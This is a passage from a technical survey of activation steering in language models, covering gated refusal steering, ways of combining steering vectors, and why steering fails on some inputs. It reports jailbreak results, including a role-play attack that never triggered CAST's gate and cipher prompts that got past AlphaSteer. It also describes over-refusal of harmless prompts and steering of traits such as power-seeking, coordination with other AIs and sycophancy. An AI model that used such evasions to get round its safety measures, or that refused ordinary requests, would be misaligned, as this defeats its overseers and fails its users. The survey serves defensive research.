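The first mask, m_sep, is fixed in advance. For each entry, it uses the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted example has a higher value than a randomly chosen wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means that the entry carries no information. GAPS keeps the entry only if the probability is more than seven standard errors from 0.5. The standard error is

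√[(N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁ N₂)]

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples. With 700 of each, it is 0.0154, so an entry passes if its probability is below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The second mask, m_post, depends on the current token. For each entry, GAPS models the values from unwanted examples with one normal distribution and those from wanted examples with another. It steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted distribution. For example, if the unwanted mean is 2, the wanted mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, a value of 1 is equally likely under both, so GAPS steers a value of 1.6 and leaves 0.3 alone.

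This rule can fail when the two distributions have different spreads. If the unwanted distribution has a standard deviation of 2, a value of −4 is also more likely under it than under the wanted one. The steering vector's entry is 0 − 2 = −2, so the edit moves the value to −6, further from both means. Such extreme values should be rare.

The next table shows results at layer 15 of two small models, again each at the best steering strength within limits of 5% on perplexity and 3% on MMLU. Concept removal measures how often a concept such as "church" or "balloon" still appears, as a percentage of the unsteered rate.

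| Method | Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen3 1.7B | Concept removal, Gemma 3 | Concept removal, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53% | 59% |

The largest gain is on Gemma 3, where adding GAPS to DSAS reduces toxicity from 3.52% to 0.48%. Part of this gain comes from using more of the permitted increase in perplexity, which is 16.54 with GAPS, 15.76 with DSAS alone and 16.06 without steering. The second mask alone gives a cleaner comparison because it reduces toxicity to 1.26% with a perplexity of 15.29, lower than with DSAS alone. It beat the fixed mask in seven of the eight combinations of model, task and token gate, so an entry's current value matters more than whether the entry can carry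 the concept at all.

Fereidouni and colleagues point out that the second mask treats unwanted and wanted text as equally common. In the example with equal spreads, if only 10% of text were unwanted, the boundary would move from 1 to 2.1, and the gate would leave many more entries unchanged. They have not yet tested other settings.

### An edit that nearly vanishes on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer has no separate gate. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a new vector from each activation:

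h′ = h + αΔh

The aim is to have Δh ≈ 0 for harmless prompts and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones, where r is a refusal vector computed as a difference of means.

The method first finds directions in which harmless activations have almost no component. These are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues, where the columns of H are many harmless activations. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation in these directions, so Ph is close to zero for harmless prompts. Regularised linear regression then finds a matrix M that maps Ph to r for harmful prompts, and Δ = MP.

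For example, suppose all harmless activations lie along the first axis, as (3, 0) and (5, 0) do. P then keeps only the second entry. If a typical harmful activation is (4, 2) and r = (−1, 1), regression without a penalty gives a Δ with rows (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). It maps (4, 2) to (−1, 1) and (5, 0) to (0, 0). An unusual harmless prompt with activation (5, 0.4) receives (−0.2, 0.2), a fifth of the refusal vector. The protection therefore extends only to inputs that resemble the harmless training data. With thousands of varied prompts, harmless activations have some component along every direction, so the researchers treat a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero.

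The method was tested against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. In the table, defence is the average percentage of attacks that failed. Utility is the average of four scores: one for answering safe questions that sound dangerous, one for following instructions, and two for solving different sets of maths problems.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: defence, utility | Qwen2.5 7B: defence, utility | Gemma 2 9B: defence, utility |
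|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0, 67.1 | 20.6, 77.6 | 24.7, 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100.0, 29.1 | 100.0, 19.7 | 99.4, 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6, 30.2 | 67.3, 30.1 | 73.0, 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9, 67.3 | 97.3, 75.9 | 98.2, 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept almost all of the models' utility and stopped over 90% of attacks on average. It did worst against requests written in cipher, stopping 63% of them on Llama.

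CAST's low utility comes mostly from scoring 0% on both sets of maths problems in all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to its gate misclassifying maths problems as harmful requests. On Llama, however, applying the refusal vector to every input still left accuracy at 37% and 65% on the two sets. Even a gate that always fires should do no worse than this with the same vector and strength, so the CAST baseline must also have used a more damaging edit. In the toxicity test, CAST left MMLU accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B unchanged.

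AlphaSteer also needs much more data than a simple gate. For activations with 4,096 entries, Δ contains 16.8 million numbers per layer, compared with 4,097 for a DSAS gate. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained AlphaSteer on their small toxicity dataset, toxicity was 11.4%, 6.9% and 16.3% on the three models, worse in each case than Contrastive Activation Addition with DSAS. AlphaSteer suits an operator with a large and varied sample of harmless requests. Its performance on reasoning models and much larger models is unknown.

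### Hard or graded, per prompt or per token

A hard gate that stays closed leaves the output unchanged. A logistic gate never reaches zero, so it slightly edits every harmless token, but it depends less on the exact threshold. Neither gate has a clear advantage in the GAPS experiments, which use the same steering vector and layer for both. DSAS, which uses a logistic gate, did slightly better than CAST, which uses a hard gate, in two of the four comparisons and slightly worse in the other two.

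Whether to gate steering once per prompt or at each token depends largely on the behaviour. Refusal is a decision about a whole request, and an answer shouldn't switch between refusing and complying, so one check per prompt is sensible. It is also easy to log and inspect. Toxicity can appear halfway through an answer to a harmless prompt, where CAST's single check can't detect it, so it calls for a gate at each token. This takes little compute, since each DSAS gate needs about two arithmetic operations per entry of the activation, far fewer than the layer itself.

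A gate can also choose the steering direction. *IDEEA* computes several truthfulness directions from clusters of activations, and one version picks the direction best aligned with the current input. This avoided most of the refusals that a single fixed direction had caused. Gates are also used to combine several attributes, and Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific strengths are a kind of gate.

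### Missed triggers, false triggers and thresholds

Jailbreaks are a common cause of missed triggers, because they surround a harmful request with other text. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST raised Qwen's defence rate against GCG attacks from 22% to 96%. Against AIM, a role-playing prompt, the rate was 25% with or without steering, so the gate probably never fired. Raising α can't help when the gate doesn't fire. The remedy is to include disguised requests in the data for the condition vector, or to check the model's answer as well as the prompt.

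False triggers are most likely on harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested CAST, AlphaSteer and two other steering methods on prompts of this kind. For each of a set of requests that a model had answered harmfully, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reused the dangerous words. Steering often made the model refuse the harmless prompts even when MMLU scores barely changed. MMLU is a poor test of a gate because few of its questions are close to the line between harmful and harmless.

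The harm from a false trigger depends on how long the edit lasts. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) adds a vector to speech models when the user interrupts. Adding it at random wrong moments lowered answer quality only gradually as the errors became more frequent. With CAST, one wrong decision can replace the entire answer with a refusal.

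Thresholds don't transfer between models. In Hermes 2 Pro, useful values for all conditions lay between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness condition in Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Even two models derived from the same Llama 3 8B needed different settings, with s < 0.048 at layer 7 for Hermes and s < 0.065 at layer 8 for NeuralDaredevil. Whether a condition fires above or below its threshold also varies, with three of the six Hermes conditions firing above and three below. An operator who replaces or fine-tunes the model therefore has to repeat the search for these settings. Lee, Padhi and colleagues needed an hour or less for most experiments, and the search took up most of that time.

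## Combining several steering vectors

A user may want an answer that is both short and in German. CAST's rules can decide which vectors a prompt calls for, but if it calls for two at once, the operator still has to combine them. The simplest method adds both, each with its own coefficient:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Adding several vectors at once is most likely to work if they are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, and if each is effective at the layer where it is added. Adding a vector perpendicular to the first leaves the activation's projection onto the first unchanged. If the lengths differ, the longer vector dominates the sum. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B. The longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, 1.4 times as long halfway through the model, and 1.6 times as long at layer 21. With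 equal coefficients, the sum of two perpendicular vectors of lengths 2.8 and 1 lies 20 degrees from the longer one and 70 degrees from the shorter. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 corrects this imbalance, but their directions may still overlap.

### Two pairs of tones

At layer 14 of the same model, the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46, and those for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and both coefficients are 1. The projection onto v₁ then changes by

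v₁·(v₁ + v₂) = 1 + c

where c is the cosine, and the projection onto v₂ changes by the same amount. The casual and empathetic pair gets 1.46 along each direction, almost half as much again as intended. The concise and expert pair gets only 0.55.

Changing both projections by exactly 1 requires

α₁ + cα₂ = 1 and cα₁ + α₂ = 1

The solution is α₁ = α₂ = 1/(1 + c).

| Pair | Cosine | Change along each, coefficients of 1 | Coefficients that give 1 | Length of the corrected sum |
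|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| Any perpendicular pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |

The last column shows that combining opposed vectors takes a longer edit than combining perpendicular ones. For the concise and expert pair, the edit is 35% longer, which brings the model closer to over-steering. With more than two vectors, the same approach gives one equation per vector.

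Equal projections don't guarantee equal changes in behaviour. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the vectors for nervousness and carelessness are positively correlated, but that steering with the nervousness vector raised carelessness only 18% as much as nervousness. Some tones also place conflicting demands on the text, which no choice of coefficients can remove. For example, the prompts behind the expert vector asked for technical terms and research citations, while those behind the concise vector asked for as few words as possible.

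### Language and conciseness

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026), Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues concluded that simply adding two steering vectors works if each has the right layer and strength. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. One vector is the difference between the mean activations for texts in a language such as German and for texts in English. The other is the difference between the mean activations for prompts with and without a request for a short answer.

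They rescaled both vectors to length 1 and chose the layers and strengths (α) by testing each vector alone. The language vector worked best in early layers and the conciseness vector nearer the middle. In the 8B Llama, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with α = 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with α = 6.

The score for the pair is the harmonic mean of three measures: how often a classifier recognises the target language, how much shorter the answer is than the unsteered one, and how relevant it is. Most languages scored high in the 14B Qwen model, the best of the four. But in all four models, steering with the pair generally scored below prompting for a short answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages. The measures are also lenient. One German answer that the paper presents as a success responds to a question about vaccines and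 herd immunity with ungrammatical fragments that never mention herd immunity.

The language and conciseness vectors are nearly perpendicular, except for a slight overlap at late layers in some languages. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the uneven results. They added both vectors at earlier layers, so the overlap can be at most an indirect cause.

### Why *ORBIT* reached a different conclusion

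In *ORBIT* (June 2026), Ghasemi and colleagues call adding vectors unstable for tones and personality traits. Their results conflict with the September study less than this description suggests. Adding two vectors raised the average target score in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.93 points out of 10, compared with 0.80 to 2.78 points for a single vector. The September study compared its pair of vectors with a prompt, while *ORBIT* compared its pairs with an unsteered model, which could explain why the two papers describe partial success differently.

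The metrics also leave different amounts of room for improvement. An unsteered model answers English questions in English, so it scores close to zero for German, whereas the unsteered Llama 3.2 3B already scored 7.5 out of 10 for expertise in one test. In *ORBIT*, the judge model's average rating of unsteered Llama 3.2 3B answers rose from 3.80 when it rated one tone to 5.06 when it rated two, even though the experiment used every combination and so counted each tone equally. The judge probably gives higher ratings when asked about several tones together, which leaves less room for the pair to improve.

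The attributes also differ, since an answer can easily be both short and in German, but it is harder for one to be both concise and expert. Overlapping directions can't be the whole explanation, because adding two personality vectors to Qwen2.5 7B raised the average score only from 1.66 to 1.69, even though most of these vectors overlapped little.

The third difference is that *ORBIT*'s baseline added both vectors at one layer, while the September study used a separate layer for each. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) had already compared these options. When it merged several vectors into one, only the vector for preferring immediate rewards still had a substantial effect. Adding the vectors at different places in the model worked better and barely reduced general ability. The choice of layers therefore probably explains part of the disagreement,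 but how much is unknown because the September study did not also test its pair at a shared layer.

### Steering format and length together

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, also used separate layers. They built each vector by subtracting the activation for a plain request from the activation for the same request with an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. For format instructions, they set each token's projection onto the vector to the average projection for prompts that contain the instruction, which amounts to affine editing with α = 1. When the prompt didn't include the format instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% across four small models.

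They used a fixed coefficient for length, because a response can be more or less brief. In one example, a film plot written by Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was 324 words long without steering, 81 at α = 20 and 23 at α = 40.

Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 for format and length at once, adding each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone, and compliance with both instructions improved. Compliance also improved when they steered the model to write in lowercase and avoid a given word. They expect conflicting instructions to be harder to combine.

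The vector built from instructions not to use a word made that word more likely, presumably because the instructions mention it. Subtracting the vector for including the word successfully made the model avoid it.

Adding two overlapping steering vectors at different layers doesn't remove the overlap, because the residual stream carries the first vector forward to the layer where the second is added. But the layers in between can respond to the first vector before the second is added.

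### Orthogonalisation and order

Another remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular. The usual procedure keeps v₁ and removes from v₂ its component along v₁:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂·v₁)v₁

For the concise and expert vectors, adding v₁ + v₂′ changes the projection onto v₁ by 1 but the projection onto v₂ by only 0.35, compared with 0.55 for both under plain addition. Whichever trait comes second in the orthogonalization is weakened.

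Removing the part a vector shares with others can also make it much less effective. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making all its trait vectors strictly perpendicular substantially reduced their effect. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trains the vectors in sequence, so that each accounts for the shifts caused by earlier ones, and reports less overlap between them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a single direction for the combined target, which avoids the problem but requires a new vector for every combination.

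*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) orthogonalises the coordinates and keeps the original vectors. Its "parameterized steering" sets the activation's projection to a target, much as affine editing does. When two vectors overlap, the second edit changes the projection set by the first. For example, if both projections start at 0, setting the concise projection to 1 and then the expert projection to 1 leaves the concise one at 0.35.

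To avoid this, they write the activation as

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where u₁ and u₂ are the steering vectors at length 1 and r is perpendicular to both. The method then sets z₁ and z₂ directly. For example, let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The activation (2.2, 1.6) has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2. Setting z₁ to 3 gives (4.2, 1.6), and z₂ is still 2, so the order of the edits doesn't matter. The method rescales each coordinate so that −1 and +1 correspond to the averages for negative and positive examples.

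They tested this on two-option questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. The score for a trait is the difference between the logits of the two answers. The table shows how much the score for one trait varied when they changed the strength of the other, so lower is better.

| Measured trait and other trait | Cosine | Addition | Setting, measured trait first | Setting, measured trait last | Setting in the new coordinates |
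|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, coordination with other AIs | 0.87 | 2.17 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Average over ten correlated pairings | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Wealth-seeking, preference for immediate reward | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Much of the improvement comes from setting a value instead of adding to it. In the last row, where the cosine is 0.03, the new coordinates change almost nothing, yet the variation still falls by more than half. For correlated traits, the new coordinates remove the dependence on order, but their variation (0.83) is higher than the average of the two orders (0.67). They also keep a wide range of control. With the other trait at +1, moving the first from −1 to +1 changed its score by 1.79 under addition, 3.04 under ordinary setting and 3.51 in the new coordinates.

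Some interference remained in a test that steered the model towards warmth and away from sycophancy. Sycophancy fell from 85% to 51.5% with both addition and the new coordinates, but warmth also fell, from 61.5% to 30% with addition and to 43% with the new coordinates. A version that shifts z₁ and z₂ by fixed amounts reached 42% warmth. This is puzzling, because increasing z₁ by δ adds δu₁ to the activation, which is plain addition.

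### One rotation for all attributes

Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering rotates activations in a plane for one attribute, and a second rotation in an overlapping plane can undo the first. ORBIT instead makes a single rotation in a subspace that contains the planes of all the attributes. It edits the normalised input to every attention and MLP part, at each token of the answer:

1. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace and the perpendicular remainder.
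2. For each attribute's direction d, rescaled to length 1, compute a gate g = max(0, −h·d). The gate is zero if the token already points towards the attribute.
3. Multiply each direction by its gate and add the results to get a target direction.
4. Turn the part inside the subspace to the target direction, keep its length, and put the remainder back. If every gate is zero, leave the token alone.

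Suppose the first two entries correspond to the two attributes, and h = (−3, −4, 12). The gates are 3 and 4, and the result is (3, 4, 12), which has the same length as h. If h is (−3, 4, 12) instead, only the first gate opens. The published pseudocode then gives (5, 0, 12), so the second attribute's projection falls from 4 to 0 even though it was already positive. According to the paper's overview, the rotation can shrink to a single attribute's plane, which would avoid this.

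Rotation has little effect when the activation's component in the subspace is small. An optional boost therefore adds each attribute's difference of means, multiplied by that attribute's gate and a tuned strength. The table shows the average gain over the unsteered model, in points out of 10, when steering one, two or three attributes at once.

| Model and attributes | Addition: one, two, three | ORBIT: one, two, three |
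|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 1.95, 0.66, 0.27 | 2.31, 0.88, 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tones | 2.78, 0.93, 0.41 | 2.93, 1.37, 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tones | 1.94, 0.69, 0.58 | 2.28, 1.11, 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, traits | 1.26, 0.74, 0.41 | 2.56, 2.27, 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, traits | 1.60, 0.03, 0.05 | 2.19, 1.78, 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits | 0.80, 0.58, 0.35 | 1.51, 1.67, 1.97 |

ORBIT has a clear advantage on personality traits, such as humour, empathy and deception. On tones, its gains shrink almost as much as addition's, and with three tones it does slightly worse than addition on two of the models. On Llama 3.2 3B, both methods left the weakest of three tones about one point below its unsteered level.

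Rotation contributes little of the advantage on traits. In one test on pairs of traits in Qwen, rotation alone raised the score from an unsteered 2.13 to 2.43, and adding the boost raised it to 3.51. Most of the gain therefore comes from the boost, which is a gated addition at every layer, whereas the baseline added its vectors at a single layer without a gate. Doubling the boost lowered coherence from 82 to 57 out of 100.

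Another experiment compared ORBIT with simpler ways of combining two rotations. ORBIT raised the score for concise tone from 5.75 to 6.38 and the score for expert tone from 7.50 to 7.69, while averaging two separate rotations gave 6.13 and 7.69. All the scores in this experiment are multiples of 1/16, which suggests only about 16 answers per method, so the 0.25 difference in the concise scores could come from a single answer.

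### Gates that learn to work together

A fixed coefficient can't respond to what another vector has already changed. In October 2026, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, replaced each coefficient with a learned function of the activation:

α = w·h + b

Each attribute has its own w and b at every layer, and the steering vectors stay fixed as differences of means. Unlike the DSAS gate, this gate has no upper or lower limit, so it can also subtract its vector. For two attributes in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, training sets about 262,000 parameters.

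Training has two stages. The first trains each gate alone on 60 examples of the desired output, using the language-modelling loss and a penalty that keeps α near a strength that worked when held constant. The second trains both gates together with both vectors active, so that each gate learns from activations that the other has altered.

The test covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as humour, formality or step-by-step reasoning, for 126 combinations. Scores run from 0 to 100.

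| Method | Average score for a pair |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

Gates must be trained together to give most of their benefit on pairs of attributes. Separately trained gates averaged 84.1 on single attributes, more than prompting's 80.3, but fell well below prompting when combined. Some drop is expected, because steering two attributes at once has to do well on more measures. ORBIT's advantage over addition also disappeared in this test.

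The vectors were nearly perpendicular here too, so perpendicular directions are not enough for addition to work. But the constant-strength baseline added both vectors at every layer, at strengths tuned for each vector alone. This is harsher than the method in the September study, which added each vector at only one layer, so the baseline's low score doesn't contradict that study.

Training the gates together also reduced the damage to general knowledge. On four multiple-choice tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with a pair of jointly trained gates and 41.6% with a pair of constant strengths.

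In Llama 3.1 8B, joint training made the gates more active at the same time, but the share of cases where both added or both subtracted their vectors fell from 71% to 39%. A gate's output therefore no longer shows how strongly the model is expressing its attribute. Joint training must also be repeated for each combination, while addition and ORBIT can combine existing vectors immediately.

### Testing a pair

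An average score can hide a pair in which one attribute improves and the other gets worse. The following procedure measures each attribute's loss:

1. Choose a layer and strength for each vector, and compute the vectors' cosine and lengths.
2. Generate answers to the same new prompts without steering, with each vector alone, and with both.
3. Score every answer for both attributes, in separate requests to the judge, and for relevance.
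4. For each attribute, subtract its gain in the pair from its gain with its own vector alone.
5. If the method applies its edits in sequence, repeat the test in the opposite order.

Suppose the results for a concise and an expert vector are as follows:

| Steering | Concision | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 |
| Concise vector | 8 | 5 |
| Expert vector | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 6 | 7 |

Concision rises 3 points with the concise vector alone but only 1 point with both vectors. Half of this 2-point loss comes from the expert vector, which lowers concision by 1 point on its own. The other half appears only when both vectors are active. Expertise is 1 point lower with both vectors than with the expert vector alone, which matches the 1 point that the concise vector takes off expertise on its own.

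If the loss comes from one vector's side effect, it makes sense to adjust the two coefficients first. Applying the vectors at separate layers or training their gates jointly is worth trying when the loss appears only in combination.

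## Testing a steered model: inputs that fail and damage elsewhere

Most steering papers report a score averaged over many inputs. This average can rise even when the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and it doesn't reveal damage to abilities the test didn't measure. Anyone who plans to use a steered model needs to test for both problems.

### Steerability as a slope

For a two-option question, let m be the logit of the answer that shows the target behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. At m = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at m = 1 the target answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits m against α, or roughly how much m rises per unit of α. If the slope is negative, the vector makes the target behaviour less likely on that input, and researchers call the input anti-steerable.

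The table shows invented values of m for four questions.

| Question | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The average rises by 1 for each unit of α, even though questions 3 and 4 move the wrong way. On question 4, the model switches from the target answer to the other one at α = 1. The slope of the average always equals the average of the slopes, so a few inputs with large positive slopes can make steering look successful even when many others have small negative ones.

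A single slope can also be misleading. The sycophancy vector that Panickssery and colleagues built for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has a slope of +0.02, even though adding the vector lowered the score.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse steerability input by input. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 sets of two-option questions, most written by a language model to test personality traits, beliefs and risky behaviours. They used 40% of each set to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with α between −1.5 and 1.5.

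Slopes varied widely within every set, and each set included some negative ones. In several sets, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the test questions. Most slopes in the set on willingness to accept a neutral change of goals clustered around a clearly positive value, while those in the set on preference for immediate reward formed two separate clusters. The researchers repeated the search for the best layer on the sets with the worst results and almost always found the same layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

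Part of the explanation is a bias towards particular answer tokens. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 per unit of α, but its bias towards the letter "B" over "A" adds another 1.5 when "B" is the target answer and subtracts 1.5 when "A" is. The slope is then 2.5 on the "B" questions and −0.5 on the "A" questions. The average over a balanced set is still 1, but m falls as α increases on half of the questions.

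Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had randomised the letters when building the vectors. The favoured letter differed between behaviours, while "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". The usual correction for a model's preference for one letter doesn't help, because it changes m before steering but not the slope. In some sets these biases explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

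Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so the share of failing inputs may be different in free text. It may be lower, since a bias towards "B" can't affect a free-text answer. It may also be higher, since vectors that shift multiple-choice answers sometimes have little effect on free text.

They also tested whether vectors carry over to new prompts. They added a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question, and applied the vector built from prompts without that sentence. Across the sets, the rank correlation between steerability on the original and changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Behaviours that steer better than others on the original prompts therefore tend to do so on the changed ones too, but the average effect was smaller on the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

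Vectors carried over somewhat better from one prompt to another when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both. This is a drawback, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do. But the correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so a large difference in behaviour between the prompts doesn't mean the vector will fail.

Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. The rank correlation between behaviours' steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.769, even though the models differ in size and training data. A behaviour that is hard to steer in one model will probably be hard to steer in another.

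### Predicting failure from the training activations

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, published online in February 2026, examines why steering works so much better for some behaviours than others. It covers 36 question sets of the same kinds on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 contrast pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

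Two properties of the training activations predicted these differences. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final steering vector. For example, the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3) average to (4, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.8 with that average. The differences (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8) have the same length as the first two, but they average to (1.4, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.28 with it. In the second case, adding the average moves an activation in a direction that accounts for little of either pair's difference.

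There is a quick way to estimate directional agreement. If all the differences have length n, their average cosine with the steering vector v is

average of (d·v) / (n‖v‖) = (v·v) / (n‖v‖) = ‖v‖ / n

where d is the difference for one pair. A steering vector much shorter than the typical difference is therefore a warning sign. In the sets that steered best, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to a cosine of around 0.5. In the worst sets they were more than four times as long.

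The second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun projects both groups onto it and computes

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋) / 2]

If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. Raising the standard deviations to 2 lowers d′ to 1, and many negative examples then lie further along the vector than many positive ones. Higher values of both predictors correlated with a larger average effect and with fewer inputs on which steering shifted the model's behavior the wrong way.

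A classifier trained on the same activations is a poorer guide to whether steering will work. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups, showed no overlap between the groups even for a behaviour that steered badly. A linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of training examples when there are only 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each.

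The lengths of the differences, relative to their average, varied about equally in sets that steered well and sets that steered badly, so variation in length does not explain the failures. This suggests that tuning α for each input would not make steering work for a behaviour whose pairs have differences that point in different directions.

Changing the format of the training prompts did not help either. Braun compared seven formats, each using a different combination of the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 between formats, but no format was clearly best. With every format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of test questions.

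Adding instructions and examples increased directional agreement, probably because the pairs then shared much of their text, but it didn't make steering more reliable. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one format, but raising it by changing the format doesn't improve the vector.

Braun concludes that the failures come from how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction often approximates badly. Behaviours that steered badly with one prompt format usually did so with the others, which supports this conclusion. Individual questions were less consistent, and for some pairs of formats, the questions that responded well to one format's vector tended to respond badly to the other's. If the representation were the only cause, a question that failed with one vector should fail with most of them. A different vector may therefore work on some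 of the failing inputs, even if no single vector works on all of them.

The evidence is correlational and comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. But both measures use activations the researcher has already recorded, so checking them before steering takes almost no extra work.

### Which parts of the model carry the effect

In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha traced how a refusal vector works inside Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering. For every connection between two parts of the model, they estimated how much changing its value from unsteered to steered would shift the next-token prediction towards the steered answer.

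They then steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to preserve 85% of the vector's effect on the logits. Randomly chosen sets twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

In two of the models, the analysis was repeated with vectors trained using a language-modelling loss and a preference loss. The pairwise cosine similarities between these vectors and the difference-of-means vector were only 0.10 to 0.42. But their important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act through the same parts of the model.

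An attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads, and values that determine what it copies from them. The researchers blocked the vector's influence on the scores and on the values separately to find out which matters. The table shows how many percentage points steering success fell, averaged over the three models and two tasks (causing refusals and removing them).

| Blocked influence | Drop in steering success |
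|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 9 |
| All changes to attention values | 64 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP inputs | 45 |

The refusal vector works mainly by changing what attention heads copy and the input to the MLPs. It hardly depends on changing which tokens the heads attend to.

The researchers added the vector to every token, which may partly explain this. Each token's value then shifts by roughly the same vector u. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the direct contribution to its output is also roughly u, whichever tokens it reads. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two tokens give 0.7u + 0.3u = u. Attention scores might matter more for methods that edit only a few tokens.

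Comparing the shift u with the unembedding vectors of words also helps with interpretation. For one head in Gemma, all three refusal vectors gave words similar to "forbidden", including one that matched no meaningful words when compared with the vocabulary directly.

Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the vectors' entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the effect, provided they chose the entries by their estimated influence on the output.

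These results cover only one behaviour, refusal, at one layer per model, and the researchers did not examine the MLP parts closely. Refusal is also unusually easy to steer. The study explains how a successful vector works, but not why vectors for other behaviours fail.

### Variation between models

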